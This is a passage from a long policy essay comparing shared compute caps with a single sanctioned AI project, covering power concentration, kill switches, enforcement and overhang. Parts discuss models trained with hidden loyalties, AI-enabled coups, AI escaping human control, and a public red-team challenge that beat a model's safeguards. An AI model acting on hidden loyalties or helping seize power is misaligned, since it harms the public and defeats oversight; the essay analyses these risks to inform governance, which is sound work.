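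### Have releases slowed?

Companies continued to release new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, shortly before Amodei's essay, and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Constantin reports that, on 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow, for a leap in its Gemini model. Anthropic's pause on releases did delay some of its launches.

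Measured AI progress shows no slowing either. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June, Felstead put the doubling time for this length at roughly four months. On 20 November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

It is too early to judge much about the new measures from either kind of evidence. Much of the work behind this autumn's models came before the September essay, and the model Anthropic delayed will not begin pretraining until January at the earliest. The measures are also small. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, six weeks of progress increases it by about 30%. Amodei is right that six weeks is a substantial delay between companies rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only a small part of the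 year or two he hopes for.

The 14-day wait would have even less effect. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time. They could use the previous model during the wait, so research would slow by much less than 15%.

### What a law would change

During these months, the companies never agreed on a ceiling, and nobody had the power to punish a company for going too fast, so their conduct is not evidence that a shared cap can't hold. Antitrust law also gave them a reason not to agree, and a statute would remove that reason. They may have failed to set a common limit as much because of legal advice as because of rivalry.

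The episode is better evidence about how a cap would work in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training without going out of business, and Anthropic let outsiders examine its research closely enough to dispute its conclusions. A regulator could use the same kind of access, provided the company couldn't control what the regulator told other inspectors. But the two companies chose when to stop and for how long. No one has tested whether a company would obey an order to stop for a year with a rival close behind.

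Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough, because a single company that defects can endanger everyone. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the law Amodei wants. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit models to mandatory tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, perhaps through a compulsory waiting period, and moderate the pace of capability gains across the industry. The state would enforce these limits, though they might not be set in FLOP.

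Such a law may not pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

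An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and no Chinese company signed the accord. Amodei would combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Those measures could prolong an American lead, which would make domestic limits easier to keep. But they would slow China without its consent, and Beijing would have little reason to respond to American limits of that kind by adopting its own.

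## Whose power would each arrangement increase?

Any limit on AI gives power to whoever enforces it and to anyone exempt from it. For instance, the law Amodei wants would let American officials block the release of a company's model. But a single body need not have both the power to stop a model and the power to own one.

| What a few people could control | Who would have it under a monopoly | Who would have it under a shared cap |
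|---|---|---|
| The strongest models | The project | Every developer at the ceiling, and the owners of older models above it if those stay legal |
| Expert knowledge | The project's staff | Staff at many companies, though inspectors would see much of it |
| Chips | Mostly the project | Their present owners, who would need permission for some uses |
| Income | The project's shareholders or its government | The companies, with less to fear from newcomers |
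| Authority to inspect and punish | The governments behind the project | An agency, and the governments that control it |

A monopoly can put everything in the table under one body. In Forethought's Intelsat-style plan, the member governments would control the models and the chips and take much of the profit. They would also vote on how to enforce the rules and on which outside countries remained in good standing. The agency in MIRI's draft would have a great deal of authority over other people's chips, but it would have no models of its own and nothing to sell.

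### What changes when there is only one project

Hadshar and Davidson think that merging the Western AGI developers would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they could easily be wrong.

Their first reason is that a project without rivals has nobody to expose it if its model favours its makers. Engineers at a competing company have the skill to notice this and a commercial reason to tell people. The public would also get less access to the best AI. Competing companies have to sell their best systems soon and fairly cheaply, while a single project could keep its best model for itself and sell a much weaker one.

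The project would also be closer to the government. The president has limited time, so five companies couldn't all work as closely with the White House as one project could. The project would gain the state's money and legal powers, the state would gain the strongest AI, and neither would be well placed to restrain the other.

Finally, a single project would make it easier to give a model a hidden loyalty, which means training it to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Outsiders might find such a loyalty by testing the model, but fewer independent experts would be able to run those tests if there were only one project.

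*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a protection against coups. People who seize a country have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could do their work instead. The paper warns of AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as planning or hacking. A monopoly makes exclusive access much more likely, and its closeness to one head of government makes open obedience more likely too.

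Having several projects gives plotters more places to try. If each of five companies had a 2% chance of producing a model with an undetected hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10%. A single project with twice the risk of any one company would have only a 4% chance. But a disloyal model at one of the five companies would be up against four others of similar strength, which would not exist if there were only one project. A low shared cap also helps, because a less capable model is less useful to a plotter whatever its loyalties.

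Whether a monopoly is worth the extra risk of a coup depends on how dangerous AI would be otherwise. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that a monopoly cut that risk by a fifth but added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the risk of catastrophe started at 8%, the monopoly would lower it by 1.6 points, which would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than about a third as bad as catastrophe. With a starting risk of 50%, the reduction would be 10 points, and the monopoly would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. People who agree about the risk of a coup can therefore still disagree about a monopoly.

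### Counting the votes in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's Intelsat plan is meant to provide the benefits of a monopoly without giving one country control of superintelligence. Its first safeguard is voting in proportion to shares: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders combined, 10% for countries in good standing and 23% for later members to buy.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI should obey or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the vote. If every share carried a vote, the United States would be almost 15 points short on its own, and the support of all the other founders would bring it to only 67%.

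However, companies' shares carry no votes, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, not for countries that merely stay in good standing. The United States would therefore have 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78%, before anyone else bought in. If two-thirds means two-thirds of the shares that carry votes, the United States could make every major decision alone until other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. If large companies bought most of those points, the United States would keep that power permanently.

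Forethought's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this because the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree. But the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement. Anyone using the draft would need to restore it, because the voting shares alone do little to restrain the country with the most power.

### What happens if the United States stops obeying

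Votes bind a government only while it respects them, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine founders to agree.

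Suppose the American government sends troops into the data centres on its own soil when AGI is nearly finished. The other founders use their switches, which work only if nobody in the building can disconnect them. The stored weights stay encrypted, but a model has to be decrypted to run. If it was running when the troops arrived, the weights were already in the memory of chips that the troops now control. Special hardware might keep the weights secret even from whoever controls the building. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

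Even a perfect lock might not hold the United States back for long. If the project had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, as many as the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, the United States could use its half to repeat a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks at 40% utilisation. It would need people who knew the project's methods, but the contractor would probably be an American company. Losing the other half of the chips would set the project back by about three months if effective compute was growing fifteenfold a year.

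Those weeks could still matter. Congress or the courts might intervene, and engineers might refuse to work. The Netherlands and Japan could stop supplying chipmaking equipment, though that would take much longer to have an effect. All of these checks work only while the government still needs other people. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power. The Intelsat safeguards could do so only until the project has AI that can replace the people who might resist.

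The draft treaty has a more promising idea, which is to constrain the AI's instructions so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. Such an AI could refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers have sometimes done. But the founders would need to check for hidden loyalties, ideally with their own experts and full access to training. Those checks would be easier in an international project than in a national one. Hastings-Woodhouse asks a national project to prepare for an internal power grab and to let staff object through a representative who keeps their names secret. Those measures could expose a plot by the project's managers, but they would help much less if the president were part of it.

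Forethought also argues that coalitions are safer because few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. This is a good argument for requiring many governments to agree, but it doesn't help much if one country's president can seize half the chips without asking the others.

### The power of whoever controls the chips

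A cap avoids creating an owner of superintelligence, but someone would still have to enforce it. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have enough power to risk a permanent authoritarian society, and that such a future could be worse than no future at all. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, accepts some of those controls and some checks on customers, but thinks strict global control would probably add more danger than it removed.

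The essay's main point is that a government can control the uranium that goes into a power station without knowing what anyone does with the electricity, but inspectors would have to look at all kinds of legitimate work done on AI chips to find the dangerous part. After months of searching, the author concluded that there was probably no technical way to identify the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private.

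An enforcer could also be captured. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a framework for governing large numbers of interacting AI agents, warns that people or AI systems could take over central safety infrastructure and use it as a weapon. Under MIRI's draft, whoever captured the agency would gain detailed information about AI chips and control over their movement. Members would send the agency a register of their large chip clusters every 90 days, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. They would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and need the agency's approval for each move. The agency could also order a country to gather its chips in fewer places. A corrupt agency could delay one country's chips while approving another's, and a government planning to seize the chips on its own territory would know where to find them.

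MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would leave almost every individual's own computer alone. It would still affect people who rent computing from a large data centre, because inspectors would check what its chips were doing. Scher and colleagues want to avoid ever lowering the limit far enough to cover home computers. They say monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it worked, and this is one of their reasons for restricting research into better methods.

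But restricting research requires watching researchers. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Carlsmith expects that it would take much more frightening surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms than to control chips. A long cap may therefore force governments to choose between watching a small group of people very closely and watching many computers. They would need less surveillance of either kind if they accepted some cheating or if the cap lasted only a few years.

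A monopoly also has to keep everyone else below a capability limit, so it needs an enforcer with many of the same powers as one that enforces shared limits.

### Companies that are already at the top

A cap can also protect companies that already have large models. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including some trained with hundreds of times more compute than a newcomer would be allowed to use. Better methods would eventually let a new company catch up, but the draft would restrict work on them. The more effective those restrictions were, the longer the older companies would keep their advantage.

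Subscribers suing the leading AI companies already object that slower progress would give them less for their money. A legal ceiling could also raise prices, because the established companies would no longer fear a better product from a new competitor.

The draft also caps further training, which would limit the damage by keeping the established companies from improving their old models much. The damage would also be smaller because newcomers could build products on the best Chinese models, which anyone can download and which trail the American ones by a matter of months. Miotti's 2023 treaty would remove the advantage altogether by banning older models above the line, but the people who use those models would lose them too. A government that wanted to keep the models could regulate prices or make the owners license them to competitors.

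If a cap applies to everyone's models, a strict one helps newcomers more than a loose one because more firms can afford to reach it.

### A council of two

In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council of the United States and China would appoint the agency's head and set and fund its budget. Both countries would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the agency. Other countries could join some of the council's discussions if invited, but would have no vote.

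The vetoes would protect the United States and China from each other, but they wouldn't protect other countries from the two acting together. The two governments could agree to exempt a large training run in each country, for example by calling it medical research, and a third country could do little except object. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the governing board of the nuclear inspectorate, but that board has 35 countries on it and none has a veto. They expect the council might later admit other powerful states. They started with two because a small group can act quickly and no agreement would work without those two.

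This would be hard for middle powers to accept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants them to develop advanced AI together before they become more dependent on the two leaders, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as examples of what they can do jointly. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid most of the work such a partnership would be meant to do.

The two arrangements would therefore suit different governments. China would get a veto under MIRI's draft. Under Intelsat for AGI, it would get about 1% of the equity and no vote if it stayed outside the project in good standing. Germany would have no vote on MIRI's council, but as a founder of the Intelsat project it would have a small voting share, a kill switch and part of the key. The United States would do well under either, though only the Intelsat plan would let it outvote everyone else on ordinary decisions.

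### Why an inspector is less dangerous than an owner

Defenders of a cap reply that an inspector gains no superior model if it builds nothing, like the aviation regulator in Carlsmith's comparison. A corrupt AI inspector could take bribes, leak secrets or shut down a company it disliked, but it wouldn't have a vast AI workforce that it could order to plan a coup.

Scher and colleagues add that doing nothing also concentrates power. They think that if a company built an obedient superintelligence on the present course, one to ten people might control it. A cap would prevent anyone from having that much power and give governments time to decide who should have it. To keep the enforcer in check, they suggest giving it narrow legal powers, requiring it to be transparent and having several countries control it.

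This reply seems right about ordinary inspection, and it describes a large advantage of a cap over a monopoly. The reply is weaker when the cap needs a very strong enforcer. Carlsmith is most worried about a country or coalition that uses AI to achieve military dominance and then imposes limits on everyone else. That country or coalition would have both the best AI and the authority to punish, so the arrangement would be a monopoly in practice.

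A rising ceiling creates a milder version of the problem. Inspectors enforcing a fixed limit can mostly count chips and operations. Inspectors deciding whether a more capable model is safe would need to understand how it works, including methods the developer wants to hide from its rivals. Their agency would then collect some of the world's most valuable knowledge. If Chinese inspectors could read American methods, Carlsmith expects the US government to assume that the Chinese government would soon have them. Chinese access to those methods would reduce the US lead and could help any secret project in China.

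Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. One body could count chips while another approved training runs, so that capturing one wouldn't give anyone control of both. This would make the system slower, so it would work best with a cap low enough that a few weeks' delay did no harm.

### Several laboratories instead of one

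In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes a middle course in which non-profit laboratories in several countries would work together on defending democracy and human rights and on protecting people from AI that escapes human control. The laboratories would be independent of governments but have an international, democratic mandate. Bengio presents the network as a plan B in case regulation fails to stop dangerous AI.

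The network would avoid several of the problems Hadshar and Davidson describe. Scientists in one laboratory could test another's models for hidden loyalties, and no president would have all the laboratories within reach. If a government seized one of five laboratories with equally strong models, the other four could still resist that government. The 1946 plan for atomic energy spread its plants among countries for the same reason.

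However, thieves would have more places to attack, and laboratories that share all their methods might share the same mistakes. The network wouldn't end a race by itself, because private companies could keep racing. If governments banned everyone else from frontier work, the network would become a sanctioned monopoly with several branches. That looks safer than putting everything in one building, provided each branch had its own chips and the right to publish its objections.

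### Calls for public ownership

In 2026 American politicians began to argue about who should own AI companies as well as how to regulate them. At the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. As Fortune (2026) describes it, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. A public fund would hold the shares, have votes and board seats, and eventually send people money. Half of OpenAI alone would be worth about $2,000 for every American at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September.

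Days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in the same companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said he was no fan of the bill (Ma, 2026).

A public stake in three competing companies would spread their income more widely but leave them separate and racing, unless the fund used its votes to slow them. Whoever controlled the fund would have half the votes in all three companies. That would bring them all closer to one government, an effect Hadshar and Davidson fear from a merger, without providing the merger's main benefit. Letting an independent board cast the votes, or giving the public the money without the votes, would reduce that danger.

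Others want full public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors lose faith in them. Congress would oversee the research, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, as they do water and electricity. The laboratories would work on useful AI rather than AGI, and would limit training resources according to the public benefit. Separating research from computing is a sensible precaution, because nobody would control both. Google, Meta and xAI would still be free to race, though, so the proposal would remove two competitors without creating a monopoly.

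Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes that the government use the Defense Production Act to take the companies from their owners without paying them. This would be legally difficult because it is unclear whether the Act would allow even a monopoly over chips, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

All of these plans assume a government that answers to the public. Ackerman wants to take a dangerous weapon away from a few rich men, and thedavidsj warns against creating new controls while democracy is weakening. Both fears are reasonable. A public laboratory is more accountable than a private one if Congress, the courts and the press can see what it does and stop it. Without that oversight, nationalisation would give the companies' power to the president.

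### The libertarian objection

Free-market groups reject both central ownership and strict limits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) says the debate is shifting from whether to regulate AI to who should own it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns companies outright, and "soft" versions such as government stakes or profit-sharing deals. He also considers global bans on AI development extreme.

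Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that people find out through competition between many firms. If officials own part of the industry, they will have to decide which companies and uses of AI deserve support. He thinks this would harm innovation and free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

This is a strong argument against letting a government choose what AI is for. It is weaker as an answer to a race, because competition tempts developers to cut their precautions. It also understates how concentrated the market already is, with five American developers controlling millions of the most advanced chips. A rule that applies to everyone could include a shared cap, provided the government gave no company special treatment. A libertarian who took the danger seriously would have more reason to accept a narrow limit on the largest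 training runs than to accept a state-owned project.

### What better design can fix

Hadshar and Davidson think that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They are probably right about many of these dangers. Negotiators could add countries to MIRI's council, end the advantage of older models or prevent one president from controlling a project without giving up the cap or the monopoly they wanted. Both arrangements involve some control over other people's chips, but it can be light or oppressive depending on how low the limit is and how long it lasts.

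Sole possession of the strongest models is harder to fix, because it is the purpose of a monopoly. Votes, switches and divided keys can govern how the project uses those models only while its most powerful member accepts them. That member has less reason to accept them as the project gets further ahead. An outside limit on the project's lead, like the ceiling on Bilge's laboratory, would therefore restrain a monopoly more reliably than a better voting system.

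## How would each arrangement end?

In most of the drafts, the limits on developers are expected to be raised or removed one day. Under a shared cap, someone must then decide again who may go further first. Under a monopoly, the sanctioned project already has that permission, but it remains undecided when anyone else may follow. The expected ending also affects how developers behave in the meantime. Companies that expect unrestricted competition in two years will spend those two years preparing for it.

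Carlsmith divides restraint into stopping dangerous development ("red-lighting"), making progress on safety meanwhile, and approving the next step once it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). Designers of caps have concentrated on red-lighting, and Finke observes that how to end the caps has received little attention.

How long a stop must last depends on who does the safety research. If AI systems can do most of it, a few years might be enough, provided the rules leave researchers with capable models and enough chips to run them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, so that better researchers could work on the problem. Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade. He thinks a large coalition could hold a cap for a few years, perhaps longer, but doubts it could do so for decades. If methods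 keep improving at their past pace, an outsider with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years.

### What would count as safe enough?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until most of the public firmly backed the attempt. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans took a similar view. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might wait for researchers to build up a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They also list agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

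Finke expects companies to try to meet the wording of any such test, whatever its purpose, and opponents of AI to try to keep the limit in place after the danger has passed. Even a test run in good faith can lead a government to raise its cap too soon. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

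Counting accidents is simpler, but a good record under a cap is weak evidence that models above it would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately.

Carlsmith objects to very high fixed standards because waiting also carries risks. If safe superintelligence would end ordinary death and other threats to human survival, each year of delay would expose a living person to roughly a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives, and humanity to roughly a 0.1% chance of destruction by something else, such as an engineered pandemic. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

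Under Carlsmith's rule, the first year of a halt would easily pass if it cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. The tenth year would fail if it cut the risk from 2% to 1.95%, even though many scientists would still refuse to call a 2% risk safe. The rule makes sense in principle, but a regulator would have to know how fast the risk was falling. MIRI set its cap so low because it thinks nobody can estimate that.

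### Who approves the next step?

If the first company to satisfy the inspectors may advance alone, developers will race for approval, and the winner will get the lead that the cap was meant to prevent. If everyone has to wait until all are ready, the least careful developer will delay the rest, and a government that feared falling behind could hold up its rivals by never presenting a convincing case. Plan A would avoid both problems by raising the American and Chinese ceilings together, but some developers might then reach the new level without knowing how to do it safely.

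Joint approval pressures rivals to share their methods. A company's argument that its next model will be safe depends on how it plans to train that model, so evaluators need to see the plan. The United States and China have no neutral party to evaluate such plans, so whatever one side shows the evaluators is likely to reach the other.

A shared cap could turn into a monopoly without anyone choosing one. Once both governments know the leader's methods, the leader has much less reason to keep a separate project. If those are the only methods that seem safe, everyone else has to adopt them before advancing. Two countries that use the same methods, admit each other's experts and advance on the same day are close to running one project. Carlsmith sees considerable momentum in this direction.

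Governments could try to approve progress without sharing so much. Carlsmith suggests more neutral evaluators, or AI systems that help with the checking. An AI evaluator might read a company's methods and report only a verdict, but both governments would have to trust the evaluator, a smaller version of the problem they started with. Each government could instead judge its own developers while its rival checked only that they stayed under the ceiling. That would protect secrets, but a government in a hurry could approve something dangerous.

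If a ceiling rises on a published schedule, the two sides don't have to judge together when to raise it, but it rises whether or not safety research has kept pace. Letting either side block the next rise would help, though a government might do so because it was behind rather than because it was worried about safety. A schedule with this veto still looks like the most workable choice for rivals that can't share secrets, because the old limit stays in force when they disagree. A long disagreement would be a problem, however, because chips and methods keep improving while the limit stays the same.

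### What a six-month pause buys

Overhang is progress in chips and methods that builds up under a limit and that developers can use quickly once the limit ends. Calero argues that overhang can cancel the benefit of a short pause.

Suppose the effective compute available to the leading developer doubles every three months, close to the fifteenfold yearly growth in the earlier example of an American lead. Call today's level 1, and suppose AI becomes dangerous at 64, which is six doublings, or 18 months, away. Suppose too that safety researchers learn most from models between 16 and 64. Without any limit, the leading developer passes through that range between months 12 and 18, so researchers have six months to study those models before AI becomes dangerous.

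Now governments pause larger training runs from month 6 to month 12:

1. At month 6 the best model is at level 4, and the pause keeps it there.
2. Chips and methods continue to improve. By month 12 a developer could train a model at level 16, so there is a fourfold overhang.
3. The pause ends, and developers take three months to catch up with where they would have been. They go from 4 to 32 in that time, doubling every month instead of every three.
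4. They pass level 16 in month 14 and reach 64 in month 18, exactly as they would have without a pause.

The pause hasn't delayed the danger, and it has cut the useful period from six months to four. The result depends on when the pause begins and how much progress continues during it.

| Policy | Useful period begins | AI becomes dangerous | Useful months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
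| Six-month pause from month 6 | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 |
| The same pause, with chips and methods improving at half speed | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 |
| Six-month pause from month 15 | Month 12 | Month 22 | 10 |
| A cap from month 6 that doubles every six months | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 |

The slowly rising cap does best here because it is still in force during the useful period, but it also builds up the most overhang. By month 30 the cap allows level 64, and a developer that broke it could make a sixteenfold jump to 1,024 if chips and methods had kept improving at full speed. The example assumes that regulators can adjust the cap to account for better methods.

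Calero thinks overhang might grow more slowly under a long limit. Companies would buy fewer chips, and because chipmakers learn by producing in volume, chips would improve more slowly. A government could also raise the cap gradually until progress slowed for other reasons, such as training runs reaching a practical limit on size, so that there would be no sudden release. But Calero is uncertain about all of this because it depends on how the chip industry responds.

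A pause starting in month 15 adds four useful months, so Calero mainly objects to pausing too early. But it is hard to know when month 15 has come. Calero accepts that a complete pause may be right if researchers would learn little more from stronger models, or if they need more time than slowing down can provide.

An early pause may be worthwhile even if catch-up later cancels some of the delay. In the third row of the table, the pause delays the danger by three months, which gives researchers three more months with weaker models. Carlsmith expects the first stretch of extra time to reduce the risk most, because researchers can start with the easiest improvements. For the same reason, a leader might slow down alone and use up its lead on safety, which he calls "burning a lead". It would have only a few months and could end up level with its rivals, but any safety methods it published in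 that time would still be useful to all of them.

### A halt first, a laboratory later

Some plans use a shared limit and then a single project. In *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, countries would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and only then develop the science for transformative AI that stays under human control. The plan also includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared the plan to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

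MIRI's position is closer to this than its opposition to an exempt project suggests. It lists a monitored global project among the possible conditions for lifting its ban. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it also suggests that a long moratorium might involve a slow, cautious international project, a "CERN for AI", though it says governments can mostly leave this question for later.

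Waiting would let countries design the laboratory without a rival about to overtake them, and after years of common limits they might no longer have much of a lead to protect. But they would still have to agree on who controlled it. Finke points out that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits could end, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

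Twenty years is also long enough for an enormous overhang to build up. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about a billionfold. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but a twenty-year halt clearly depends on restricting research as well as chips. When the halt ended, the laboratory would first have to decide how little of the accumulated progress to use.

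Other plans use both arrangements at once. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would sort AI systems into tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and developers of higher-risk ones would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop or run very high-risk systems. Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. If governments moved a type of system to a lower tier whenever researchers learned to control it, the limits could end one ability at a time, and the laboratory would study each ability before companies could sell it.

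Another proposal would gather most of the world's frontier chips, including those that run models, in a few jointly monitored facilities. An international organisation would develop advanced AI there, while member states watched how people used it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips. The sites would be far from cities, so a state could destroy them as a last resort if someone captured the organisation.

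This arrangement avoids much of the approval problem, because members would already be sharing the work. It is a sanctioned monopoly that is supposed to shrink. As the situation became safer, countries would take back more of the computing for approved uses, and the organisation would mostly monitor them. But as better methods reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous research, the organisation would have to bring more of the world's computing under its control. The 30% rule makes stopping much easier than continuing, which is sensible in an emergency but could leave work suspended for years because of an unrelated quarrel.

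### How does a monopoly end?

A project could give up its monopoly by releasing its models, letting competitors in, or both. It could also keep the monopoly permanently.

Releasing a model's weights would be quick and irreversible, and would give the project's abilities to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse them. Selling access is safer because the project can cut off a customer, but that control also leaves its monopoly intact.

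Competitors could enter if the project licensed its methods to several companies and raised the limit on outside training. They would start from a much more advanced level than today's developers, with the same reasons to hurry. The race would resume unless a shared cap replaced the monopoly. The monopoly would have helped if the project had used its time to find safety methods that the newcomers could copy, and if somebody required them to copy those methods.

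Forethought wants its Intelsat-style project to have at least a short-term monopoly and to avoid settling major questions permanently. The United States would have enough votes to block major decisions, which would include releasing weights, passing intellectual property to private companies and amending the treaty. The treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

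That deadline could come too late. Forethought itself considers the possibility that AI research becomes 100,000 times more compute-efficient within a year, and the project would eventually build superintelligence. Five years after AGI, the other members might be bargaining with a government that no longer needed their money, chips or scientists. If the talks failed, the project would presumably continue under the interim rules, which would suit whoever controlled it. The members would get better terms by agreeing before AGI on how the arrangement ends.

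The original Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. Governments founded it under interim rules in 1964, agreed on permanent ones in 1971, and turned it into a private company in 2001. But owning satellites never made Intelsat strong enough to ignore the governments that had created it.

Under the proposal in *Taking control*, the MAGIC consortium would have unusual control over its own future because it would set the compute limit for everyone else and update it as methods improved. The good reason for this is that the people doing the most advanced research would know best what a given amount of compute could produce. But they would also be deciding whether their own laboratory ever faced a competitor. An outside body could take their advice and set the limit itself, much as governments often consult a company's engineers without letting them write the safety rules.

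### End dates, reviews and ways out

Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none included a test for whether it had succeeded. Most explain how an unhappy member can leave. The draft AI agreements vary widely in how long they would last and who could change them.

| Draft | How long it lasts | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No end date, with a review conference every three years | The United States and China, if both agree |
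| Finke | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | The members, if they agree on conditions |
| Forethought | Until permanent terms replace it, within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Members with two-thirds of the votes |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Meant for the long term | MAGIC, which sets the limit on others |

Finke borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to particular cuts. The AI agreement would impose its limits at once and later set the conditions for raising them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.

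If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the deal for two years or let it end. A government that wanted to race could therefore end the deal just by refusing every proposal. In MIRI's draft, the limits continue unless the United States and China both want to change them, so the more cautious of the two can keep them by doing nothing. MIRI's default is safer once the agreement is in force, but Finke's might persuade more governments to sign. An end date also lets companies prepare by stockpiling chips and saving up unused methods, which they could use all at once when the limits lapsed.

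A treaty without an end date can still end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, saying that the treaty stopped it from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states.

Both draft AI agreements let a country leave because of extraordinary events. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If the notice period were much longer, an outsider might catch up before the departing country was free to respond. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

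A government leaving in order to race would hardly do that willingly. Under MIRI's draft, it could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack if it worked towards superintelligence. That could strongly deter a small country. If the United States or China wanted to leave, the other would have to choose between accepting a new race and threatening a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues suggest the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres beforehand, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips.

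*Keep the Future Human* describes a simpler way for a country that pauses first to end its pause. The United States would ask companies to stop training above 10²⁷ FLOP, urge other countries to do the same, and warn them that it might lift its pause if they refused. The warning gives rivals a reason to pause too, provided they care more about the United States pausing than about continuing their own training.
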